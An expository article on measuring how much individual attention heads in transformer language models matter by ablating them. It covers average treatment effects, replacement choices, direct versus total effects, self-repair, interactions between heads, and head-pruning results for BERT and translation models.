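# Measuring the influence of single attention heads by removing them

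## What it means to remove a head and average the effect

An attention head is one of many small units that work in parallel inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. To measure how much a head matters to some behaviour of a model, researchers usually run the model on a set of prompts with and without the head, and average the difference in the output. They borrowed this idea from statistics, where it is called an average treatment effect, and they commonly read the result as the head's influence.

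Removing attention heads to measure their influence is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. Researchers turned to it partly because attention weights had proved unreliable as explanations. Each head gives weights to the words of the prompt, and these are easy to plot, so many people took the plots as explanations of the model's answers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two 2019 studies that discredited this habit. One showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. The other found that removing the words with the highest weights often changed little. Removing a head and observing the output gives firmer evidence in one respect, because an intervention, unlike a plot, can establish a cause. The strength of that evidence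 depends on exactly what the researcher removes and what then happens in the rest of the network.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model takes a text and scores every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) by how well it would continue that text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in a way that makes single heads easy to see. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector called the embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers follows, each with a set of attention heads and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small conventional network that works on each token position separately. Heads and MLPs compute something from the current vector and add the result to it. No layer overwrites the vector,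 so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, the unembedding, to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

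Heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another, and each head does this in three steps. First, it compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, again with a softmax. Then it computes a second, shorter vector for each of those positions and takes the weighted average of these shorter vectors. This average, written $r^h$ for head $h$, typically has 64 or 128 entries. Finally, the head multiplies $r^h$ by a matrix that expands it to the full width of the residual stream.

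Descriptions of the transformer usually present the last step differently. They stack the short vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. But if one cuts $W_O$ into blocks of columns, one block per head, the product falls apart into a sum:

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^n\end{bmatrix}=\sum_{h=1}^{n} W_O^h\, r^h .$$

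Each head's result passes through its own slice of the output projection, and the layer adds the pieces to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as independent and additive for this reason. This is true of what the heads in a layer write to the stream, but their effects on the model's answer may not be independent or additive, because later layers, the final scaling and the softmax all process the sum first.

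### Taking one head out

Since the layer's output is a sum over heads, removing a head means striking one term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, do it with a mask variable $\xi_h$ that takes the value 1 or 0:

$$\text{output of the attention layer}=\sum_{h=1}^{n} \xi_h\, W_O^h\, r^h .$$

The model runs normally when every $\xi_h$ is 1. Setting one $\xi_h$ to 0 removes that head during that run, while the rest of the model keeps its trained weights and processes whatever input it now receives. Interpretability researchers call this ablation. It requires no retraining, and setting the mask back to 1 restores the original model.

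The mask has to be applied before the heads' outputs are mixed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy programming mistake in which the researcher zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the projection. Because every number in that output is already a sum over all the heads, this damages each head a little without removing any of them.

Striking the term altogether is only one option. More generally, the researcher swaps the head's output for some replacement value that does not carry its normal information, and four choices are common:

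- Zero replacement puts nothing in the head's place.
- Mean replacement uses the head's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample replacement uses the output the head gave on some other prompt, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual replacement uses the head's output on a matched prompt in which only the information of interest differs, for instance one name.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these four operations are better understood as different doses than as versions of the same operation. Suppose a unit has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false statement that otherwise matches it. On their scale, the normal value counts as +1, the value from the false statement as −1, and the midpoint, 2, as 0. Setting the unit to zero then gives a dose of −2, which is a stronger push towards "false" than the false statement itself would supply,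 even though "zero" sounds like the mildest option. With other activations, setting the unit to zero would give a different dose.

The researcher also chooses the positions in the prompt at which to remove the head. Michel and colleagues mask a head at every position. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) replace outputs only at the final position, from which the model predicts the answer, so the head's outputs at earlier positions are unchanged. Two studies can therefore both report the effect of "removing" the same head after changing the model in different ways.

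### The average treatment effect of a removal

Rotman, Feder and Reichart (2021), in *Model Compression for Domain Adaptation through Causal Effect Estimation*, give a definition for model components in general. They wanted to shrink a text classifier without spoiling its performance on unfamiliar kinds of text, and so needed to know what each part contributed. Let $I_c$ be 1 if component $c$ is in the model and 0 if it is not, and let $\vec z(m(x))$ be the probabilities that the model $m$ gives to the possible classes of an input $x$. Then

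$$\text{ATE}(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\vec z(m(x))\mid do(I_c=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\vec z(m(x))\mid do(I_c=0)\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The $do$ notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets $I_c$. This differs from observing cases where $I_c$ happens to be 0, because those cases might also differ from the others in other ways.

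For an attention head, with prompts drawn from some collection $D$ and some numerical measure $Y$ of the output, the same idea reads

$$\text{effect}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,Y_{\text{intact}}(x)-Y_{h\text{ removed}}(x)\,\big].$$

The prompt is the patient here, and removing the head is the treatment. A treatment effect is strictly treated minus untreated, but the order above is reversed so that the number is positive when the head helps, provided a higher $Y$ is better. The term *single-head effect* will mean this quantity throughout. Some papers subtract in the other order, so it helps to check before comparing their numbers.

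A common choice for $Y$ is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. Suppose that on the prompt "The capital of France is", the intact model gives "Paris" a logit of 14 and "Rome" a logit of 10, so the logit difference is 4. If removing the head lowers the difference to 2.5, the head's effect on this prompt is 1.5. If two other prompts give effects of 0.2 and −0.5, the average effect over the three prompts is 0.4.

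Rotman and colleagues' computation differs from their definition in ways that matter to anyone who borrows it. They removed sets of four, six or eight whole layers, rather than heads, from the 12-layer model BERT, then briefly retrained the classifier and the layers next to the gaps. Their number therefore reflects both the removal and some of the repair. They also summed absolute changes. In their illustration, the probabilities of three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. This sum measures how far the predictions moved, but it has no sign, so a helpful component and a harmful one can score the same. That was fine for their purpose, because they used the number only as one of several predictors of how well a compressed model would do, but anyone who wants to call a head helpful needs the signed version.

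### Two outcomes for every prompt

These experiments have a big advantage over drug trials, because researchers can run the same model on the same input with and without the head. A patient in a trial either takes the drug or does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person otherwise. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Trials get around it by comparing groups of patients, but the groups must be alike. If doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, it would look worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding.

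Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models do not have this problem. One can run the same prompt through both the intact and the altered model and record both outcomes. Each prompt appears on both sides of the comparison, so differences between prompts cannot be mistaken for an effect of the head. The calculation is also deterministic, apart from rounding and the random draw in resample replacement. Ahmad and colleagues treat a run of the model as a fixed causal system whose only outside input is the prompt. On this view, the difference for a given prompt can be computed directly and does not have to be estimated.

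Generalising from the tested prompts to other prompts introduces uncertainty, part of which is ordinary sampling error. If the effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 independently drawn prompts has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so a measured average effect of 0.05 cannot be distinguished from zero. Running the same prompts again does not reduce this error, because it gives no information about how other prompts would behave. For this reason, Li and colleagues report no confidence interval over prompts for some of their conditions, which consist of one fixed prompt at each setting.

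Sampling error is a bigger problem when one tests many heads and then looks at the largest effects. If none of BERT's 144 heads had any true average effect, about seven would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, removed heads one at a time to test whether particular heads make a model's predictions match human reading times less well. In a model with 48 heads, at one stage of its training and on one collection of reading times, heads that tracked repeated text more strongly tended to improve the match more when removed, with a correlation of 0.7. But they computed 200 such correlations across models, training stages and data sets, and none stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. Testing selected heads again on fresh prompts is a good safeguard, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations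 Support Causal Claims?* makes it a condition for drawing causal conclusions from a removal.

However many prompts we use, we still have to choose which kinds to include in the collection $D$. Li and colleagues gave the model Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words shifted when the counts changed from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. When all the Bs came first, removing a single head reduced the shift by about 91%. When only the order was changed, so that the Cs came first, removing twelve heads chosen by the same procedure reduced it by only about 66%. (The shift was also about eight times larger in the second case, so there was more to remove.) An average over both kinds of prompt would describe neither very well.

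The measure $Y$ is also a choice. Kadem and Zheng report that accuracy, loss and other measures can rank the same heads in contradictory ways. For example, if removing a head reduces the logit difference from 4 to 2, the right token still ranks ahead of its rival, so accuracy on that pair of tokens does not change and the head appears to do nothing. This is why the conditions in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* include a continuous measure that is not at its ceiling or floor. The replacement value is another choice, and a confidence interval that treats all these choices as settled will understate the real uncertainty.

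An effect is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since disturbing a network anywhere may do some harm. Li and colleagues picked eight heads using only their artificial prompts, then removed them while the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on average. Removing random sets of eight heads, spread over the layers in the same way, lowered it by 0.8 points.

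### Direct and total effects

A head can affect the answer directly or indirectly. Its output stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding, where it directly raises some logits and lowers others. Later heads and MLPs also read that output and may write something different because of it, which is the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues explain the distinction with a drug that acts directly on an illness but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which affects the illness too, so the drug also acts indirectly through the aspirin.

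Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turn this into three recipes:

- For the *direct effect*, let the model run normally up to the end, then subtract the head's output from the residual stream and add the replacement value. Later components never encounter the change.
- For the *indirect effect*, put in the replacement value at the head's own layer, so that later components respond to it, and at the very end swap the original output back in.
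- For the *total effect*, put in the replacement value and leave it there.

Ordinary removal with a mask gives the total effect, which can differ a good deal from the direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and a later head that normally contributes nothing contributes 2 once the earlier head is gone. The direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Later parts of the model change what they write, so removing the head lowers the logit difference by less than the head's direct effect. The total effect can also be larger than the direct one. A head that acts only at an earlier position in the prompt has no direct effect on the answer, because only later heads can carry its output to the final position, but its total effect may be large.

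Li and colleagues put the relation into a formula. Let $v_h$ be what head $h$ writes at the final position, and let $d$ be the unembedding vector of one answer token minus that of the other. The product $s_h=\langle v_h,d\rangle$ is the amount the head adds to the logit difference, if one ignores the scaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. With zero replacement at that position,

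$$Y_{h\text{ removed}}(x)=Y_{\text{intact}}(x)-s_h(x)+\varepsilon_h(x),$$

where $\varepsilon_h$ stands for everything else that changed. The equation is true by definition, since $\varepsilon_h$ is simply whatever remains. To use $s_h$ as a stand-in for the total effect one has to assume in addition that $\varepsilon_h$ is small, and Li and colleagues stress that the additive form of the residual stream does not guarantee it.

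The distinction matters more for some heads than for others. Gould and colleagues studied a head in the model Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3", and asked which kinds of text account for the head's improvement to the model's predictions. With resample replacement, text that called for the next item in a sequence like these accounted for 33% of the improvement by direct effect, 30% by total effect and 5.8% by indirect effect. The direct and total effects therefore support the same account of what this head is for, but the indirect effect alone would have supported a different one.

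Aoyama and Wilcox describe a variant that falls between the direct and the total effect. They first run the intact model and record every head's attention weights. They then remove one head and run the model again, keeping the other heads' attention weights fixed at the recorded values. The removal can therefore change the content that later heads pass on, but not where they attend. In their experiments, this gave results similar to those of full removal.

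The word "direct" also has another meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. In the work of Vig and colleagues, the treatment is a change to the prompt, for instance from "nurse" to "man", and the head is one of the channels through which that change might act. Their direct effect is the effect of the new word while the head stays as it was, so it includes everything that does *not* go through the head. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) observes that a path around the head always exists. Information can bypass any component through the residual stream, and it can also bypass a head through the other heads in its layer. Removing a head may therefore have little effect even if the head carries relevant information, provided that the same information also gets through elsewhere.

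### From an average to an influence

The definition of the average treatment effect asks for very little. Any head, any prompts and any replacement value will yield a number, and that number will be correct as a description of what the researcher did. To call it the head's influence is to claim more, and whether the claim holds depends on the answers to these questions:

- *Did the procedure remove the intended head and nothing else?* A mask after the output projection fails this test, and the resulting list of important heads may have little to do with the real one.
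- *Is the replacement value neutral?* If later layers never meet such a value in normal running, some of the damage comes from the strange input, and the loss of the head's information explains only the rest.
- *Does the rest of the model carry on as before?* Where self-repair occurs, the effect measures how well the model copes without the head, which may be a poor guide to what the head does when it is there. Michel and colleagues word their own conclusion with care on this point: a head whose removal changes little is redundant "given the rest of the model".
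- *Does the average describe individual prompts?* A head that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. When Michel and colleagues score the importance of heads, they take absolute values before averaging, precisely so that such opposite contributions do not cancel.
- *Do the effects of different heads add up?* People rely on this whenever they rank heads by their single effects and conclude that the top ten account for most of a behaviour, or that the bottom half could go.

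The last of the five assumptions is the easiest to miss, because removing heads one at a time never tests it. Kadem and Zheng describe it as the assumption that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present, and they say it frequently fails in neural networks.

### Two heads that each write 2

Suppose heads *a* and *b* each write the number 2, and an output $Y$ depends only on them. Removing a head replaces its 2 with 0. The *joint effect* is the intact output minus the output with both heads removed together. The *interaction* is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single-head effects. It is zero when the effects add, positive when removing both heads lowers $Y$ by more than that sum, and negative when it lowers $Y$ by less. The table gives the results for three ways $Y$ might depend on the heads.

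| Output $Y$ | Intact | One removed | Both removed | Single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $\min(a+b,\,2)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | +2 |
| $\max(0,\,a+b-2)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 | −2 |

If the output is a plain sum, the effects of removing each head alone add up to the effect of removing both. In the second row, the output is capped at 2, and either head can reach the cap alone. Removing just one head therefore has zero effect, and a researcher who relied on single-head tests would discard both heads and lose the entire output. In the third row, the output is zero unless both heads are present. Removing either head eliminates the full output of 2, so adding the two effects gives 4, twice the actual output.

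Rearranging the definition shows that the interaction equals the effect of removing *b* when *a* is already gone, minus the effect of removing *b* when *a* is still there. This is 2 − 0 in the second row and 0 − 2 in the third. So whenever the interaction is not zero, the effect of removing *b* depends on whether *a* is present, and a full description of the effect must include *a*'s state. Single-head studies always measure the effect with every other head in place.

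Averaging over prompts can hide all of this. Suppose half the prompts behave as in the second row and half as in the third. Each head's average single effect is then 1, the average joint effect is 2, and the average interaction is zero. The two heads look additive on average, though they are not additive on any prompt.

Even heads whose effects add under one measure can seem to interact under another. Suppose two heads each contribute 2 to a logit difference $Y$ of 4, and nothing else responds when they are removed. Removing one head lowers $Y$ to 2 and removing both lowers it to 0, so the effects add exactly. As Li and colleagues note, the logit difference is the log-odds between the two tokens, so the probability of the right token, counting only those two, is $1/(1+e^{-Y})$. This probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881 with one head removed and to 0.500 with both removed. The single effects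 are about 0.10 each and sum to about 0.20, but the joint effect is 0.48. For the same runs, the interaction is therefore +0.28 in probability and zero in logits.

The interaction can also be negative. If the rest of the model lowers the logit difference by 4, the difference is 0 with both heads intact, −2 with one removed and −4 with both removed. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.119 and 0.018. Each single effect is then 0.38 and their sum is 0.76, but the joint effect is still 0.48, so the interaction is −0.28. Measuring effects in probability will thus tend to make single heads look dispensable when the intact model gives the correct answer a high probability, and more important than they jointly are when that probability is near 0.5.

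### Where a transformer departs from addition

Measuring logits removes the output softmax as a source of interaction. Three other sources are inside the network, so no choice of measure can remove them.

Neurons in the MLPs can compute the two awkward functions from the table almost directly. A simple kind of MLP neuron sums its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a constant of −2, that is $\max(0, a+b-2)$. The ceiling also needs only one such neuron, since $\min(a+b,2)$ equals $2-\max(0,\,2-a-b)$. Many language models use a smoother curve in place of the sharp corner, but it behaves in much the same way. Michel and colleagues introduce the MLP as the part of the transformer that lets heads interact with one another.

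Attention also has its own softmax. If two earlier heads each add 2 to a later head's score for one position over another, removing them one at a time lowers the later head's weight on that position from 0.982 to 0.881 to 0.500, by the same arithmetic as before. The later head then multiplies its attention weights by the content it finds. When one earlier head determines where the later head looks and another supplies the content there, removing either eliminates the contribution, and removing the second after the first has no further effect. The interaction is negative, as in the third row of the table. Freezing the attention weights, as Aoyama and Wilcox do, removes attention as a source of interaction but leaves the MLPs and the scaling.

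Most models normalise the residual stream, scaling it to a standard size before each layer and again before the unembedding. Removing a head changes the size of the stream, and so changes the factor by which the model scales every other component's contribution. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their account because, apart from a variable scaling factor, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. But that variable factor makes it difficult to treat the effects of heads as additive.

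None of this shows how large interactions are in a real model. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a much wider stream, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of it and not interact. But Ahmad and colleagues found that in models where two neurons carried most of a true-or-false judgement, mildly disturbing both changed later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. Their explanation is that when only one is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal.

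## Machine translation and BERT: heads removed one at a time, then together

In 2019 Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from two trained models, first one at a time and then in groups. The group removals showed that neither model can do without most of its heads unless it is trained further, even though removing heads one at a time, which became a standard procedure, suggests on its own that most of them hardly matter.

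### Two models and two scores

The first model translates English into French. Its encoder processes the English sentence, and its decoder produces the French one token by token. The model uses attention within the English sentence, within the French text produced so far, and from the decoder to the encoder's output, which gives the decoder information about the English sentence. Each kind of attention has six layers of 16 heads, so there are 96 heads of each kind and 288 in all. The second model is BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads. The version tested had extra training on MultiNLI, a task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

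Removing a head meant setting its mask to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The metric was accuracy for BERT and BLEU for the translation model. BLEU is a number from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation. It is computed over the whole test set at once, so a single head's effect on translation is the difference between two overall scores, not strictly an average over prompts. The intact translation model scored 36.05.

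Small differences in BLEU can arise by chance. The researchers therefore drew 1,000 new test sets from the original sentences, with replacement, and compared the intact and altered models on each. A difference counts as significant if it almost always has the same sign. For BERT they used a t-test, and in both cases the threshold was p < 0.01. They report changes as the altered model's score minus the intact model's, so in this section a negative change means the model got worse.

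### One head at a time

Removing the encoder's 96 heads one at a time changed BLEU significantly for only 8 of them, and for 4 of those 8 the score went up. The largest loss was 0.53 and the largest gain was 0.24. About one head in 96 would pass a test at the 1% level by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real. In BERT, most heads could also be removed with little change in accuracy, and removing some of them raised it.

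Removing any one of the other 88 encoder heads had no significant effect, but this does not establish that those heads contribute nothing. The smallest change that passed the test was 0.15 BLEU, so a head that contributes 0.05 BLEU would also show no significant effect. Removing sixteen such heads together would lower the score by 0.8 BLEU even if their effects only added up.

Michel and colleagues checked whether the important heads would differ on other test sentences by repeating the removals on noisier text for the translation model and on other genres of writing for BERT. In both models, a head's effects on the two test sets correlated at above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. This is good evidence that the few heads at the top of the list are important beyond a single test set. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance, so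 the order of the remaining heads may depend a good deal on the test set.

### One head left in a layer

The researchers then removed all but one head from a single layer, leaving the other layers whole. They tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result. In BERT, no layer showed a significant loss, and the largest was 0.96 percentage points. In the translation model, the score fell by less than 0.4 BLEU or rose slightly for 15 of the 18 layers. The exceptions were the first encoder layer, where it fell by 1.31, and the last two layers of attention from decoder to encoder, where it fell by 1.55 and 13.56.

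These figures somewhat understate the drop in score, because the researchers chose which head to keep using the same sentences on which they scored the model. When they chose the head on one test set and scored the model on another, the drop for the last layer grew from 13.56 to 18.89.

For the encoder, the paper gives both the single-head changes and the one-survivor results, so we can check whether the effects add up. The 16 single-head changes in the first layer sum to −0.40 BLEU. To predict the result of keeping one head, we subtract that head's own change from the sum. The predictions range from −0.40 − 0.11 = −0.51, if we keep the head whose removal raised BLEU by 0.11, to −0.40 + 0.53 = +0.13, if we keep the head whose removal lowered it by 0.53. The best measured result was −1.31, so whichever head we keep, removing the other fifteen together lowers BLEU by at least 0.80 more than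 the sum of their separate effects, which is a positive interaction.

| Encoder layer | Sum of 16 single changes | Predicted change with one head left | Best measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.51 to +0.13 | −1.31 |
| 2 | +1.12 | +0.92 to +1.12 | −0.16 |
| 3 | +0.87 | +0.63 to +0.98 | +0.12 |
| 4 | +0.55 | +0.41 to +0.65 | −0.15 |
| 5 | +0.18 | −0.03 to +0.49 | +0.02 |
| 6 | +0.24 | +0.09 to +0.55 | −0.36 |

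In every layer except layer 5, even the best measured result is below the lowest prediction. In layer 2, adding up the effects of removing heads one at a time predicts that removing fifteen heads would improve the translations by about one BLEU point, but they did not improve.

Some of this gap could be noise, though. Every single-head change is measured from the same intact score, so if that score happened to be slightly low on this test set, every change is slightly too high, and summing fifteen of them multiplies the error by fifteen. The average change over all 96 encoder heads is in fact slightly positive, at about +0.03. For the effects in the first layer to add up whichever head is kept, the intact score would have to be about 0.1 BLEU too low. That would be a large error for a test that can detect changes of 0.15, but it's not impossible.

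### Pruning across the whole model

Cutting down one layer leaves all the heads in the other layers to make up for the loss. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads from everywhere in the model, 10% at a time. BERT's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can try them all, and the researchers needed an order in which to remove heads. They used this score:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

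Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The mask $\xi_h$ was either 1 or 0 before, but we can also let it vary smoothly between them. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as we start to lower $\xi_h$ from 1. If the loss kept changing at that rate until $\xi_h$ reached 0, the size of the derivative would equal the size of the head's effect on that input. $I_h$ therefore estimates how much removing the head changes the loss on average, ignoring the sign of the change on each input. One forward and one backward pass per input give the derivatives for all heads, whereas measuring the effects directly takes a separate run for each head.

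With this ordering, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable damage, but performance fell sharply after that. On some smaller tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads. The effect also depended on the kind of attention removed. The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU with 80% of the encoder's heads gone, but its performance collapsed when more than 60% of the heads connecting decoder to encoder were removed.

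Taking the absolute value keeps effects of opposite sign from cancelling, and this also changes the order in which heads are removed. Suppose that removing head A raises the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, while removing head B raises it by 0.05 on every input. The average effects are 0 and 0.05, so a ranking by average effect would remove A first, even though removing A changes the loss ten times as much on any given input. With absolute values, the scores are 0.5 and 0.05, so B is removed first. Removing A alone would leave the average loss unchanged, but its effects may no longer cancel once thirty other heads are gone. A drawback of the absolute value is that $I_h$ cannot distinguish a head that always helps from one that always does equal harm.

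They also tried pruning in the order of the measured single-head effects, and found that $I_h$ gave better results. They did not test why $I_h$ did better than the measurements it estimates, but its use of the absolute value is probably part of the reason. $I_h$ is also based on the loss, which is a finer measure than accuracy because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Since most single-head effects were too small to tell from zero, much of the order based on them must have been noise.

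Another difference is that the scores can be updated during pruning, whereas the single-head effects are all measured on the intact model. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) describes the method as recomputing $I_h$ each time some heads are removed, so later scores apply to the pruned model. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a more recent pruning method, recomputes its scores at every step, on the grounds that old scores become outdated as soon as any head is removed.

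Recomputing $I_h$ as heads are removed matters because it still measures one head at a time. In the earlier example, the output is capped at 2 and either of two heads can reach the cap alone. Scaling down either head slightly doesn't change the output, so both score zero and a fixed ranking would discard both. If we remove one head and recompute, scaling down the other even slightly lowers the output, so its score is no longer zero.

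### Choosing heads while the model adapts

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, started from a different question: how few heads does a translation model need if the rest of it can adjust? They gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and trained a finished model further with a penalty on open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{h}P(g_h\neq 0)$$

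The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty on each one. Because the gates are random during training, gradient descent can adjust their probabilities. In practice almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. Training therefore selected all the surviving heads together, without scoring any head on the assumption that all the others would stay.

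Closing 38 of the 48 encoder gates in an English–Russian model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. When Michel and colleagues removed a similar share of encoder heads without further training, the score fell by about 6 BLEU, although the models and languages differ.

The remaining heads mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. But as the number of heads shrank, some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. A closed gate therefore doesn't show that the head did nothing in the original model, because another head may have learned its function during the extra training. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) adds that if the remaining heads change too much, they no longer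 correspond to the original heads, and findings about them may not apply to the original model.

Unlike pruning by $I_h$, this method selects heads jointly and retrains the model. To separate the effects of these two changes, Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran one experiment in which they froze the model's weights and learned only a score for each head, while a mask closed most of the gates. With 24 of 72 heads left in a German–English translation model, the heads chosen by learned scores gave more than 20 BLEU, and those chosen by $I_h$ gave about 0. The weights were identical, so the choice of heads accounts for the difference. When the weights were trained too, 4 heads were enough to stay within about 4 BLEU of the full model.

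Their results for BERT also let us check whether the effects of different layers add up. For each of the 12 layers, Michel and colleagues report the change in accuracy when only the best head in that layer is kept. Adding up these changes predicts that a BERT with one head in every layer, 12 in all, would lose 3.3 percentage points from its intact accuracy of about 84% on this task. With twice as many heads left, Li, Cotterell and Sachan measured less than 50% using $I_h$ and a little over 70% using learned scores. There may be a better set of 24 heads that neither method found, but a loss of more than 10 points after a deliberate search is hard to reconcile with a prediction of about 3.

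Retraining can also make up for a poor choice of heads. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random and then trained the model further. Their translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of the heads removed, and BERT lost less than one percentage point on average with half removed. Removing heads from the layers that Voita and colleagues had found most important was no worse than sparing those layers. Good performance after pruning and retraining therefore shows that the model can work without those heads, but very little about what they did before.

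Something similar happens with heads that a pruning method has rejected. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned both heads and MLPs from BERT by the gradient score. A model built mainly from the rejected parts and retrained from BERT's original weights reached 80% on MultiNLI. The set of surviving heads also varied widely with the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. At any step most heads had similarly low scores, so many choices would have worked about equally well.

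The number of heads a model needs may change as it learns. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at successive points in its training. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell linearly as they removed more heads, and it made little difference which heads they chose. By the tenth pass, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept at least 85% of its score. So training seems to produce both the dispensable heads and the sharp drop in performance once they are gone. This fits a result in *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) that removing three-quarters of a translation model's heads early in training lowers its score by about 0.1 BLEU, but leaving them out from the start gives a worse model.

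### Does removable mean redundant?

There are at least three reasons removing one head might change nothing. The head may do nothing useful. It may do something useful that another head also does, or would do in its absence, as with the backup heads researchers later found in GPT-2. Or it may matter for something the test didn't cover. People use "redundant" for all three, but the first case is the only one in which we can discard the head without checking which others we have discarded.

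Removing heads together helps to separate the first two. If fifteen heads all do nothing, then removing all fifteen also does nothing. This was roughly true in most layers of the translation model, but not in the first encoder layer or in the last layers connecting the decoder to the encoder, so heads that can each be removed alone can't always be removed together. BERT could also lose 40% of its heads at once, for that task and with the other 60% in place.

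Most language models today are decoder-only, meaning that they have no separate encoder and just continue a text. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that many heads are also dispensable in one such model, OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads. Removing them one at a time on every task would have taken too long, so they ranked them by the gradient score. They could remove about 70% of the heads, without any retraining, before average accuracy on 14 tasks changed much. That is a far larger share than in BERT, although the full model's accuracy was already low on at least one of the tasks, so it could not fall much there. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) still uses the gradient score, combined with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention.

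Researchers still measure the effects of single heads directly, but more as a guide than as conclusive evidence. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked each head of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and measured the rise in loss on reasoning problems. A few problems produced very large increases that made the averages unstable, so the team split the problems into three or five groups and took the median of the group averages. This makes the rankings more stable, but it can hide a head that is vital on a few rare inputs.

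They then used the scores to decide which individual weights to delete, and left the heads in place. When they tried removing whole heads, performance fell sharply once they had mistakenly removed a few important ones. Removing heads is also awkward in these models because several heads share some of their weights.

How much a model depends on a few of its parts also varies with the task. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, zeroed groups of heads and MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B, following the procedure of Michel and colleagues. They first ranked the parts by how well each one's direct contribution to the output predicted the right answer. Removing the top 20 reduced the model's accuracy at choosing the definition of a medical term from 76% to chance level (20%). On a second task, deciding whether a term is jargon, removing the top-ranked parts did little more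 damage than removing random ones. However, the model started at only 59% on that task, where guessing gives 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

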